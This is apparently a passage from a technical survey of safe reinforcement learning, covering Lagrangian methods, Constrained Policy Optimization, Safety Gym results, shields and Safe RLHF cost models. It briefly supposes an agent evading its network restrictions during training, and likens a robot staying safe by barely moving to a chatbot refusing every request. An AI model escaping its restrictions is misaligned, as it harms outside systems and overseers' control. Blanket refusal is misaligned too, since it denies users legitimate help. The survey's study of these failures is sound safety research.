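The theorem concerns the value of the problem, and at the right multiplier policies can tie, as they do at λ = 1.5 in the two-action problem. It also covers every possible policy, while a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most:

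(R + λC) · α / (1 − γ)

R and C are the largest possible reward and cost of a step, α measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy in the worst state, and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With R = C = 1, λ = 2, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the error is at most 3, out of a largest possible return of 100. They concede that most networks in the literature can't imitate arbitrary policies, because they output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action. A language model outputs a probability for every token, so this limitation probably matters less for it.

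The most demanding assumption in Paternain and colleagues' convergence proof is that, for every λ, reinforcement learning gets within some fixed distance of the best policy. In a small example, an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and could use the unsafe one at most 1% of the time. With an exact shortest-path algorithm in place of learning, the gap effectively vanished. With a single learning step per round, it shrank more slowly. When they grouped the map into blocks so coarse that the policy couldn't distinguish nearby positions, the agent couldn't learn the task. For a large language model, nobody can compute the exact optimum to check how close training came.

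The theorem also applies only to a single environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers a range of possible transition probabilities, requires the budget to hold in the worst case, and gives an example in which the duality gap is not zero. The gap disappears when the range narrows to a single value.

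A zero duality gap does not guarantee that policies stay within the limit during training. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, aims to keep every policy close to the budget throughout training. At each update, it predicts the cost of a candidate policy before adopting it, using only data from the current policy π_k. The prediction relies on the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is how much more future cost follows if the agent takes action a in state s than if it follows π_k as usual. The predicted cost, or surrogate cost, of a new policy π is:

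J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

This average uses actions from the new policy but states from the old one. The formula would be exact if the states also came from the new policy. But a robot that turns left more often will reach places it rarely visited before, and the old data contain little about them.

CPO therefore searches only a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from π_k is at most δ. Among the policies in this region with a surrogate cost of at most d, it picks the one with the highest surrogate reward. Nearby policies visit similar states, which limits the error in the prediction. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's true expected cost exceeds the budget by at most:

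√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The factor √(2δ) comes from converting the KL limit into a limit on how much the action probabilities differ, and one factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how small differences in actions add up to large differences in the states the agent visits. The bound limits how far the cost can exceed the budget after each update, so the excess does not accumulate across updates as long as each update problem has a solution.

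With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400 times ε. The table compares this with the bounds for other discount factors, when the cost at every step is between 0 and 1.

| γ | Bound on the excess cost | Largest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28ε | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12.7ε | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400ε | 100 |
| 0.999 | 141,000ε | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound excludes nothing once ε reaches 0.07, because the excess it allows is then as large as the highest total cost any policy could have. Keeping the excess below 1 with ε = 1 would require a δ of about 5 billionths, two million times smaller than 0.01. ε shrinks when the new policy resembles the old one in every state, but the trust region limits only the average change, so a large change in one rarely visited state can keep ε high.

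The bound is usually worthless as a numerical safety limit, but it shows which quantities matter and why long-running tasks are harder to control than short ones. Achiam and colleagues also give a stricter update that provably stays within the budget if the first policy does, but they note that its steps may be too small for practical training when γ is close to 1.

The practical version of CPO departs further from the theory. It uses linear approximations of the reward and cost around the current policy, and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. Solving this simpler problem gives a new multiplier at every update. CPO then shortens the step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy the limits. If no permitted step satisfies the cost limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only lowers the cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by raising the cost of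 states that a learned model predicted would soon lead to unsafe ones.

In the original paper's experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for simulated robots that ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. An adaptive multiplier usually met the limit by the end of training but often over- or undercorrected along the way. These results are stronger evidence for CPO than the bound, which would have allowed much larger violations of the limit.

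### When a whole response is one action

The bound changes completely if a language model's whole response counts as a single action. Achiam and colleagues don't discuss this case, so the derivation here is an application of their formulas and not one of their results. Each episode is then one prompt x and one response y, with no later costs to discount, so γ can be 0. The cost advantage of a response is its own cost minus the average cost of the old policy's responses to the same prompt. The surrogate cost becomes:

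J_c(π_k) + E[c(x, y)] − J_c(π_k) = E[c(x, y)] = J_c(π)

The prediction is now exact. Prompts come from a dataset or from users, so the choice of policy does not affect which prompts arrive within an update. The old and new policies are evaluated on the same states, which removes the only source of error the bound accounts for. Setting γ = 0 in the bound gives the same result, since √(2δ) · 0 · ε / 1² = 0.

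Treating each token as a step gives the opposite result for the same model. Developers usually set γ to 1 in that case, which makes the bound divide by zero.

A zero in this formula does not mean that the trained model meets its budget, because other errors remain:

- **Sampling error.** Training sees a limited number of prompts and responses. If it estimates the new policy's cost from the old policy's responses, it must also weight each response by how much more likely the new policy is to write it. If each of 500 tokens becomes just 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely, and a few such responses can dominate the estimate. Sampling fresh responses from the new policy avoids the weighting but takes more computation.
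- **Approximations in the implementation.** A straight-line approximation of the cost can be wrong for any step of practical size, and a step that passes the check on sampled data may fail on other prompts.
- **Errors in the cost itself.** The derivation concerns the cost that training measures. If the cost model gives a harmful response a low score, the response uses up little of the budget.

In text-only training, then, the difficulty is measuring the cost accurately rather than predicting which states the model will reach. When an agent uses tools, its states again depend on its earlier actions, so the error that γ = 0 removed returns.

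### How the methods compare in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to test methods of this kind. Its three robots, which range from a point to a four-legged walker called Doggo, must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards such as fragile vases, moving obstacles and forbidden zones. The layout changes at random in every episode. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could be unsafe in 2.5% of steps and still comply.

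They tested CPO alongside two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a multiplier. The table shows each algorithm's average results over all 18 constrained environments, scaled so that PPO without a multiplier scores 1. Excess cost is the amount above the limit at the end of training, while the cost rate covers all of training.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
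|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods removed at least 97% of the excess cost, while CPO removed only about 40%. This contradicted the 2017 results, and Ray and colleagues attribute it to approximation errors in CPO that harder environments exposed. They also left out the learned model that gave CPO its safety margin, which may have put CPO at a disadvantage. However, CPO came close to its cost limits without that margin in the original paper, so the omission probably explains only part of the gap. Achiam is an author of both papers, which makes bias against CPO unlikely.

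The robots trained with multipliers complied partly by doing less. On the Doggo tasks, PPO with a multiplier earned no reward on average, and TRPO with a multiplier earned about 5% of what unconstrained PPO earned. A robot can be safe by barely moving, just as a chatbot can be safe by refusing every request. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and ran each setting only three times, so small differences between methods mean little.

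Later tests only partly confirm this. The PID experiments used the same suite and improved on its best published trade-off between reward and excess cost. On the Car Goal task in *Saute RL*, however, CPO and TRPO with a multiplier had average costs over training of 16.8 and 16.7, not far below the 19.9 of an unconstrained agent. A PID multiplier lowered the average to 13.7, but one episode in ten still had a cost of about 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of about 83 or more.

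Sauté RL, which penalises any episode that runs over its budget, had an average cost of only 0.2 in the same test and earned nearly as much reward. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so the rest must have had an average cost of at least 20. Rare, large violations therefore still occurred during training, even though the method is designed to keep every episode within the limit.

### When violations during training matter

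A robot can stay within its budget throughout training and still do a lot of harm. Ray and colleagues trained the simpler robots for 10 million steps, so at the permitted rate of 2.5%, a robot that met its budget after every update could still have 250,000 unsafe interactions. Ray and colleagues note that the common algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience, have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Such events are harmless in a simulator but would be intolerable on a factory floor.

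In closed text-only training, harmful samples likewise stay in the laboratory. Oscillation then matters mainly because it affects which version of the model the developer keeps. The developer can measure the cost of several saved versions and discard those over budget. That changes if developers train a model on live conversations, because real people then read its experimental answers. Ray and colleagues expected training to move this way because interaction between people and AI is hard to simulate.

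Agents that train with live tools can do damage even if no one reads their output. A command that deletes files or sends a message has the same effect during training as after release, and making the command less likely in the next update does not undo that effect. For example, an agent that got around its network restrictions during training could affect outside systems before anyone stopped the run.

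A multiplier changes only after a batch of actions has produced its costs, and CPO limits an average over many episodes. Neither can stop a particular action before it runs. If even one violation during training is unacceptable, something outside the learner has to check each action first.

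## Shields: blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield enforces its rule at every step, during training and in use, unlike a budget on expected cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically and attach it to a learning agent.

A shield has to keep the agent out of every state from which harm is unavoidable, as well as block the actions that cause harm immediately. To do this, it needs a model of what could happen next. In one of their examples, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when it has not yet broken any rule.

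### From a written rule to a set of safe actions

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in five steps:

1. Write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step".
2. Translate it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows events step by step and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule.
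3. Build an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that tracks which observations can follow which actions. It may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can.
4. Combine the two automata into a safety game. At each turn the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches an error state.
5. Compute the winning region, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid an error forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the game in this region.

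The game leaves out the MDP's transition probabilities. An outcome is either possible or impossible, and the agent has to be ready for every possible one.

The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual algorithm for the last step. It marks the error states as dangerous, then also marks as dangerous every state from which the environment can reach a dangerous state whatever the agent does, and repeats this until no states are left to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. The running time is proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows quickly with each feature that matters for safety. According to the review, current methods can handle billions of states, which may be too few for some real applications.

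The method covers only rules whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps, such as "the drone never hits a building." It doesn't cover "the drone eventually arrives," because no flight of finite length proves that the drone will never arrive.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The agent's task is to save energy, but the designers don't know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn this by trial and error. The shield can ignore this relationship.

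The specification has three parts:

- G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The second line means that when an open valve closes, it must stay closed for two more steps. The third line is the same rule for opening. The specification automaton distinguishes only three ranges of levels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. The shield keeps the tank in the middle range.

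Suppose the level is 94 litres and the agent tries to open the valve. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, so the level rises to 96, 98 and then 100. At 98 litres the valve must stay open for one more second, so the agent cannot prevent the overflow. The algorithm therefore marks "98 litres, one second left" as dangerous, then "96 litres, two seconds left", and so blocks opening the valve at 94. From 93 litres the level reaches at most 99, which is within the band, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

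Similarly, the valve may close only when the level is at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain before it may open again. The paper gives the limits of 93 and 4 litres, and the other two limits in the table follow from the same arithmetic.

| Action | Time before the next choice | Worst change in level | Allowed when the level is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 3 seconds | +6 litres | At most 93 |
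| Keep it open | 1 second | +2 litres | At most 97 |
| Close the valve | 3 seconds | −3 litres | At least 4 |
| Keep it closed | 1 second | −1 litre | At least 2 |

Some blocked actions would have done no harm. If the real inflow were always 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would raise the level to 97 at most. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield nevertheless blocks as little as its abstraction permits. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action creates some chance of a violation whatever the agent does later. Safely blocking fewer actions would require a more precise abstraction.

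### Offering a list or overriding a choice

At each step, before the agent chooses, a preemptive shield removes the unsafe actions and gives the agent a list of the safe ones. To the agent, this is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. The learning algorithm must handle a list that changes from step to step. The 2025 review notes that versions of PPO and deep Q-learning can do this, but that preemptive shields are hard to add to algorithms without such a version.

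A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. It works even with an agent whose policy is already fixed, and the agent needs no information about the shield. During training, however, the overrides can slow exploration and make it less clear which action led to a reward. To reduce these problems, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield selects the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes another only if every action in the ranking is unsafe.

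Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge with either type of shield, under two conditions. The agent must generally be able to observe the shield's state, such as how much longer the valve must stay open. A post-posed shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule.

### What an agent learns from an overridden action

Suppose the level is 95 litres, the agent chooses to open the valve, and the shield keeps it closed, which earns a reward of 5. The agent can credit that reward to "keep closed", the action that ran. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat "open", the action that the agent chose:

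- **Punish it.** "Open" gets a negative reward, say −1, so the agent can learn that it is unsafe without the tank ever overflowing.
- **Give it the same reward.** "Open" also gets 5, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

With equal rewards, the final policy may well choose to open the valve at 95 litres, because that choice never had bad consequences during training. If someone then removed the shield, the tank could overflow. Punishment makes the policy less likely to choose this but does not rule it out, because the agent weighs the penalty against its rewards. The shield therefore has to stay on after training under both methods.

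*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured this dependence in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The shield prevented collisions, and in some training runs the agent also received a reward of −100 for every blocked action. The table shows how many of 1,000 games one type of agent won after training.

| Training | Wins with the shield off | Wins with the shield on |
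|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The agent that trained without a shield did best when tested without one, because it had learned from its own collisions. Penalties helped the other agents, but those agents still did worse. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an agent learns less from a penalty for an action that might lead to a crash some steps later than from a penalty for the crash itself. With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, so the main drawback of shielded training was that the agent came to rely on the shield.

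### What the proof needs

The proof that a shielded agent never breaks its rule has four requirements. The table shows how each could fail in the water tank.

| Requirement | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule describes the harm correctly | Nobody writes a limit on the water temperature | The water can scald someone without breaking the rule |
| The shield receives correct labels | A sensor reports 90 litres when the level is 96 | The shield allows the valve to open, and the tank can overflow |
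| The abstraction includes everything that can happen | The inflow reaches 3 litres a second | Opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres |
| A safe action is always available | The valve must keep each setting for 50 seconds | Opening can add 100 litres, so it is never safe, and a closed valve eventually lets the tank run dry |

The designer discovers the last failure before anyone uses the shield. The initial state falls outside the winning region, so no shield exists and the designer has to relax the rule. The other three failures can go unnoticed because the calculation does not check whether the rule, the labels and the abstraction are correct.

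Labels are the hardest requirement to meet when a neural network produces them. The 2025 review points out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A shield around a language model would have the same problem if it relied on a learned classifier to label text as harmful.

### Why the guarantee lapses when the abstraction is wrong

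In the safety game, the set of states that count as safe is:

(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M ∖ F_M))

Q is the set of states of the specification automaton, and F is the subset in which the rule still holds. Q_M is the set of states of the abstraction, and F_M is the subset in which the environment has behaved as the abstraction predicts. The first part of the formula covers the normal case, in which the rule holds. The second part covers every case in which the abstraction has been wrong, whether or not the rule still holds.

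A mismatch between the world and the abstraction therefore counts as a win for the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the states where this happens into one "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. A shield allows every action that leads to a winning state, so a shield that followed this construction literally would allow every action after detecting a mismatch.

Without this convention, the environment could always win by making an impossible move, such as filling a half-empty tank in one second, and no shield would exist. The proof guarantees that the rule holds only as long as the abstraction does. If the tank's inflow rises to 3 litres a second, the abstraction fails and the theorem, though still true, no longer offers any protection.

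An engineer could treat the paradise state as an alarm and switch to a fallback. The 2025 review recommends a fallback such as braking or landing when a system with a probabilistic shield leaves its winning region, which is a similar case. The shield's proof doesn't cover what happens after the switch. The alarm would also work only if the labels were detailed enough to reveal the mismatch.

### Results in grids, cars and games

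Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings, one of which was a robot in two different grids.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Faster learning and no violations |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Optimal path found in only one version |
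| Simulated car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | No crashes and faster learning |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | Not given | No violations and unchanged performance |
| Water tank | The three-part specification | Under 1 second | Optimal policy found sooner |

The car that trained without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In the smaller grid, an agent with large penalties for unsafe actions and no shield never reached the highest reward. In the larger grid, only one version found the optimal path. It let the agent rank three actions and did not penalise overridden ones. Versions with penalties or with only one proposed action settled on worse paths, so penalising overridden actions can make the final policy less efficient.

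These results show that shields can require little computation and can speed up learning when their requirements hold, but provide little evidence about what happens when the requirements fail. The grid shields used exact models. In Seaquest, the agent had only the screen image, while the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

### Probabilistic shields and the total risk

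An absolute shield blocks every action if every action carries some risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) proposed shields that keep the probabilities in the model. In the 2025 review's version, the shield allows an action if, after taking it, the agent can still keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps at or below ε. The limit on the number of steps is necessary because small risks add up. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one violation in 5,000 steps is over 99%.

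The review tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had a 5% chance of being blown off course at each step, with h = 20 and ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. A lower ε led to fewer collisions. Agents allowed some risk (ε = 0.03 or 0.05) learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with ε = 0, which had to take a long detour around a building.

But this approach doesn't limit the total risk. In another of the review's examples, an agent chooses four times in a row between action A, which is safe, and action B, which leads to disaster 10% of the time. The total risk is supposed to stay within 10%. The shield allows B at every step because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that chooses B every time ends in disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

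Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both keep the risk within the limit and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. In their example, the agent moves at random to one of two places, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy may choose the fatal action in either place, as long as it doesn't choose it in both. But the shield has information only about the place the agent has reached, not about what the agent would have done in the other.

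Heck and colleagues define several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it can't guarantee that other policies will meet it. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths. It guarantees that the limit is met, but in experiments it allowed the same actions as an absolute shield.

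Their most practical option starts with the safest actions and adds recorded choices one at a time, as long as the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. This keeps the guarantee and blocks less as data accumulate, though it can require a large record of past choices. The shield may change only between episodes because, as they show, updating it after every step can let unsafe policies through.

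### Computing the shield while the agent runs

Computing the risk of every action in every state in advance can take too long. In a setting similar to the Snake game, a shield by Jansen and colleagues that looked 10 steps ahead took about six hours to compute. The Snake shield of Könighofer and colleagues analyses only the next decision, while the agent is still carrying out the last one. A snake can turn only at crossings, so the shield can do the calculation while the snake moves along a corridor. In their measurements, looking 17 steps ahead never took more than a second, and looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

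This makes shields possible in much larger environments, but the calculation has no guaranteed finishing time, so the agent must be able to wait. The shield also can't detect dangers beyond its horizon, and the agent may reach a state in which every action is risky. To avoid blocking everything in such a state, the shield uses a relative limit. It allows an action if:

δ · (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

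With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one. The limit is 2% if the safest action has a risk of 1%, and 80% if it has a risk of 40%. This rule always leaves at least one action available, but it sets no fixed limit on risk.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues built a shield that looks ahead by running the game's own emulator. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. The shield made the agents safer overall. It needs no hand-built abstraction, but it works only where the designer has an emulator that can try out an action before the agent takes it.

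### Control barrier functions

Safety games need a finite number of states, which is awkward for speeds, distances and torques. Control barrier functions apply the idea of a shield to such continuous quantities. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or more in every safe state x and negative in every unsafe one. An action is acceptable if it satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

Here α is a positive constant. The inequality lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one. At each moment, a filter replaces the agent's action with the closest one that satisfies the inequality.

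For a car approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. With α = 0.5 per second, the car may approach at up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres away, and at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away. The car keeps getting closer to the wall without hitting it.

The filter avoids computing a safety game, but someone has to find a suitable h, and there is no general method for finding one. The function must also suit what the system can physically do. To follow the rule from 20 metres at full permitted speed, the car has to brake at 5 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it can't obey the rule, and the designer needs a function that accounts for braking distance. The guarantee also depends on correct equations of motion. In its basic form, the filter keeps a system within a fixed set of states, so a timing rule like the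 valve's three seconds would require adding a timer to the state.

### Shields computed from learned dynamics

When nobody can write down the dynamics, designers can learn them from data. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Pranger and others that updates its probability estimates at run time and periodically computes new shields from them. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) objects that learning a model complicates and slows training. Its alternative needs no model, because users list the unsafe actions directly. The paper also advertises that users can leave the list incomplete and rely on the agent to generalise, but its proof of safety assumes that the list covers every unsafe action, so the proof does not cover the actions that users leave out.

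*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduces *probabilistic logic shields*, which use noisy sensor readings to make the agent's policy safer, instead of classifying each action as simply safe or unsafe. Allowing for noise is more realistic than assuming perfect sensors, but it gives up the certainty of an absolute shield.

A shield built from learned dynamics can allow unsafe actions if its data don't include the worst case. Suppose the water tank's designers don't know the largest possible inflow and use the largest they have measured, 1.8 litres a second. In the model, three seconds of inflow then add at most 5.4 litres, so the shield allows the valve to open at up to 93.6 litres. If the inflow later reaches 2.2 litres a second, the level can rise by 6.6 litres to 100.2, and the tank overflows even though the shield's arithmetic was correct.

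## Learned cost models in language-model training

A shield needs a rule that a machine can check, and nobody has written one for harmful text in general. To limit harm across everything a chatbot writes, developers can instead train a network to compute a cost and set a budget for it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) believed the method in *Safe RLHF* was the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Most of the later methods in this section change one part of that method.

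### Safety scores without a budget

Developers used separate safety scores before Safe RLHF. DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) combined a score for how much people liked a response with a classifier's estimate of whether it broke any rule on a written list. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Its training used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or if that score fell below a fixed threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

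In both cases, the developers decided how to combine the scores before training. If the trained model turned out too harmful, they had to change a weight or a threshold and train again. Dai and colleagues object that such manual adjustment makes it hard to adapt a model quickly to new uses. A budget lets the weight adjust automatically during training, but it requires a cost whose average is meaningful.

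### Two questions for the annotators

In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, they would judge a detailed answer more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. If they could choose only one overall winner, they would have to decide how much helpfulness makes up for the harm, and they would disagree about that.

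Annotators were more consistent when asked about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when asked for a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the single ones. Even with separate questions, annotators disagreed on about a third of the comparisons.

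### The cost model and its zero point

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. A cost model could learn from the harm comparisons in the same way, with the more harmful response as the "winner". But its scores would then have the arbitrary zero point described earlier, so a budget of 0 would not correspond to any particular level of harm.

Safe RLHF fixes the zero point with the safe and unsafe labels. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, the loss is:

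−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(y₂))

Here s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores. The other two terms push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The table shows what happens when every score rises by 5.

| Cost of the unsafe response | Cost of the safe response | Comparison term | Label terms | Total loss |
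|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.05 | 4.02 | 4.07 |

Dai and colleagues interpret the labels as comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero by definition. The label terms also give the scores a rough unit. The chance of an unsafe label is 50% at a cost of 0, 88% at a cost of 2 and 5% at a cost of −3.

The comparisons are still useful because they rank responses that are both safe or both unsafe. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost, an approach they attribute to Sparrow, harmlessness improved much less.

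Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that harm comparisons can outweigh safety labels when a cost model is trained on both. In their example, two responses are both safe, but annotators always judge the second to be slightly more harmful. The first has a cost of −0.9. If the second appears in twice as many comparisons as labels, the cost that best fits its data is about 0.1, which counts as unsafe. Comparing every pair among five responses to a prompt gives this ratio, with ten comparisons and five labels.

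However, this calculation counts each label once per response, while the loss that Dai and colleagues give counts both labels again for every pair. The second response then has as many label terms as comparison terms, and its best score is −0.45. The comparisons still move the score toward zero, but it stays negative.

On held-out data, a unified cost model trained on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF correctly classified 85.83% of responses as safe or unsafe. It identified the more harmful response in a pair 70.44% of the time.

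### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues begin with the strictest possible goal:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

They then relax it, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of every possible response:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

The original goal is especially hard to reach with a language model because the model gives every token a nonzero probability, so no response is ruled out unless something outside the model blocks it.

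This step changes the guarantee from a limit on every response to a limit on the average, so safe responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose half a model's responses have a cost of 2 and the other half have a cost of −2. The average is 0, so the model meets a budget of 0 even though half its responses are unsafe. Dai and colleagues used a budget of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. With a budget of −3, a quarter of the responses could still have a cost of 3 if the rest had a cost of −5.

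Safe RLHF gives safe responses negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. In the robot tasks of the earlier sections, a safe step had a cost of zero and could not offset an unsafe one, so a budget on the average cost also limited how often the robot was unsafe. The average cost in Safe RLHF has no fixed relation to the share of harmful responses.

### Training with the multiplier

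Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier λ:

λ ← λ · exp(α · λ · (average cost − d))

The average cost is a running average of the cost model's scores, and α sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the budget, a λ of 1 rises by 8% in one update, while a λ of 0.1 rises by 0.8%. This rule keeps λ positive, but a very small λ recovers slowly.

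Dai and colleagues ran the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model with basic chat skills that often gave harmful answers. Each round used new responses, labels, reward models and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added their successful prompts to the training data, a practice called red-teaming.

Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human evaluations, the final model's Elo scores were 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which means it would win about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons, respectively.

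Not all of this improvement can be attributed to the budget, because the labels and red-team prompts changed along with it. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the red-team prompts from each round, so the model had trained on similar attacks. The comparison with fixed weights gives better evidence about the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained models on r − νc with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, all seven had a worse combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF.

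### The best policy for a given multiplier

This result needs an explanation, because in theory a fixed weight can do just as well. For one prompt and a fixed λ, training with a KL penalty maximises:

Σ π(y) · (r(y) − λc(y)) − β Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

As before, π₀ is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty. The solution given earlier for the reward alone suggests the same form with r − λc in place of r:

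π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) − λc(y) = β log(π_λ(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective removes π₀ and leaves:

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the only optimal policy.

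The formula depends on the value of λ, not on how training arrived at it. A developer who fixed the weight from the start at λ*, the multiplier at which the average cost just meets the budget, would be aiming for the same policy.

Safe RLHF's training objective differs slightly from this one. It divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ but keeps the KL penalty constant at β/2, so the exponent becomes 2(r − λc) / (β(1 + λ)). The argument about fixed weights still holds if the fixed-weight run uses the same scaling.

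Finding λ* is difficult. In the two-action problem from earlier, action A has reward 10 and cost 4, action B has reward 4 and cost 0, and the budget is 1. Suppose the reference policy picks each action half the time. The table shows the average cost of the best policy.

| λ | Average cost at β = 1 | Average cost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.52 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.53 | 1.88 | 0.93 |
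| 1.775 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

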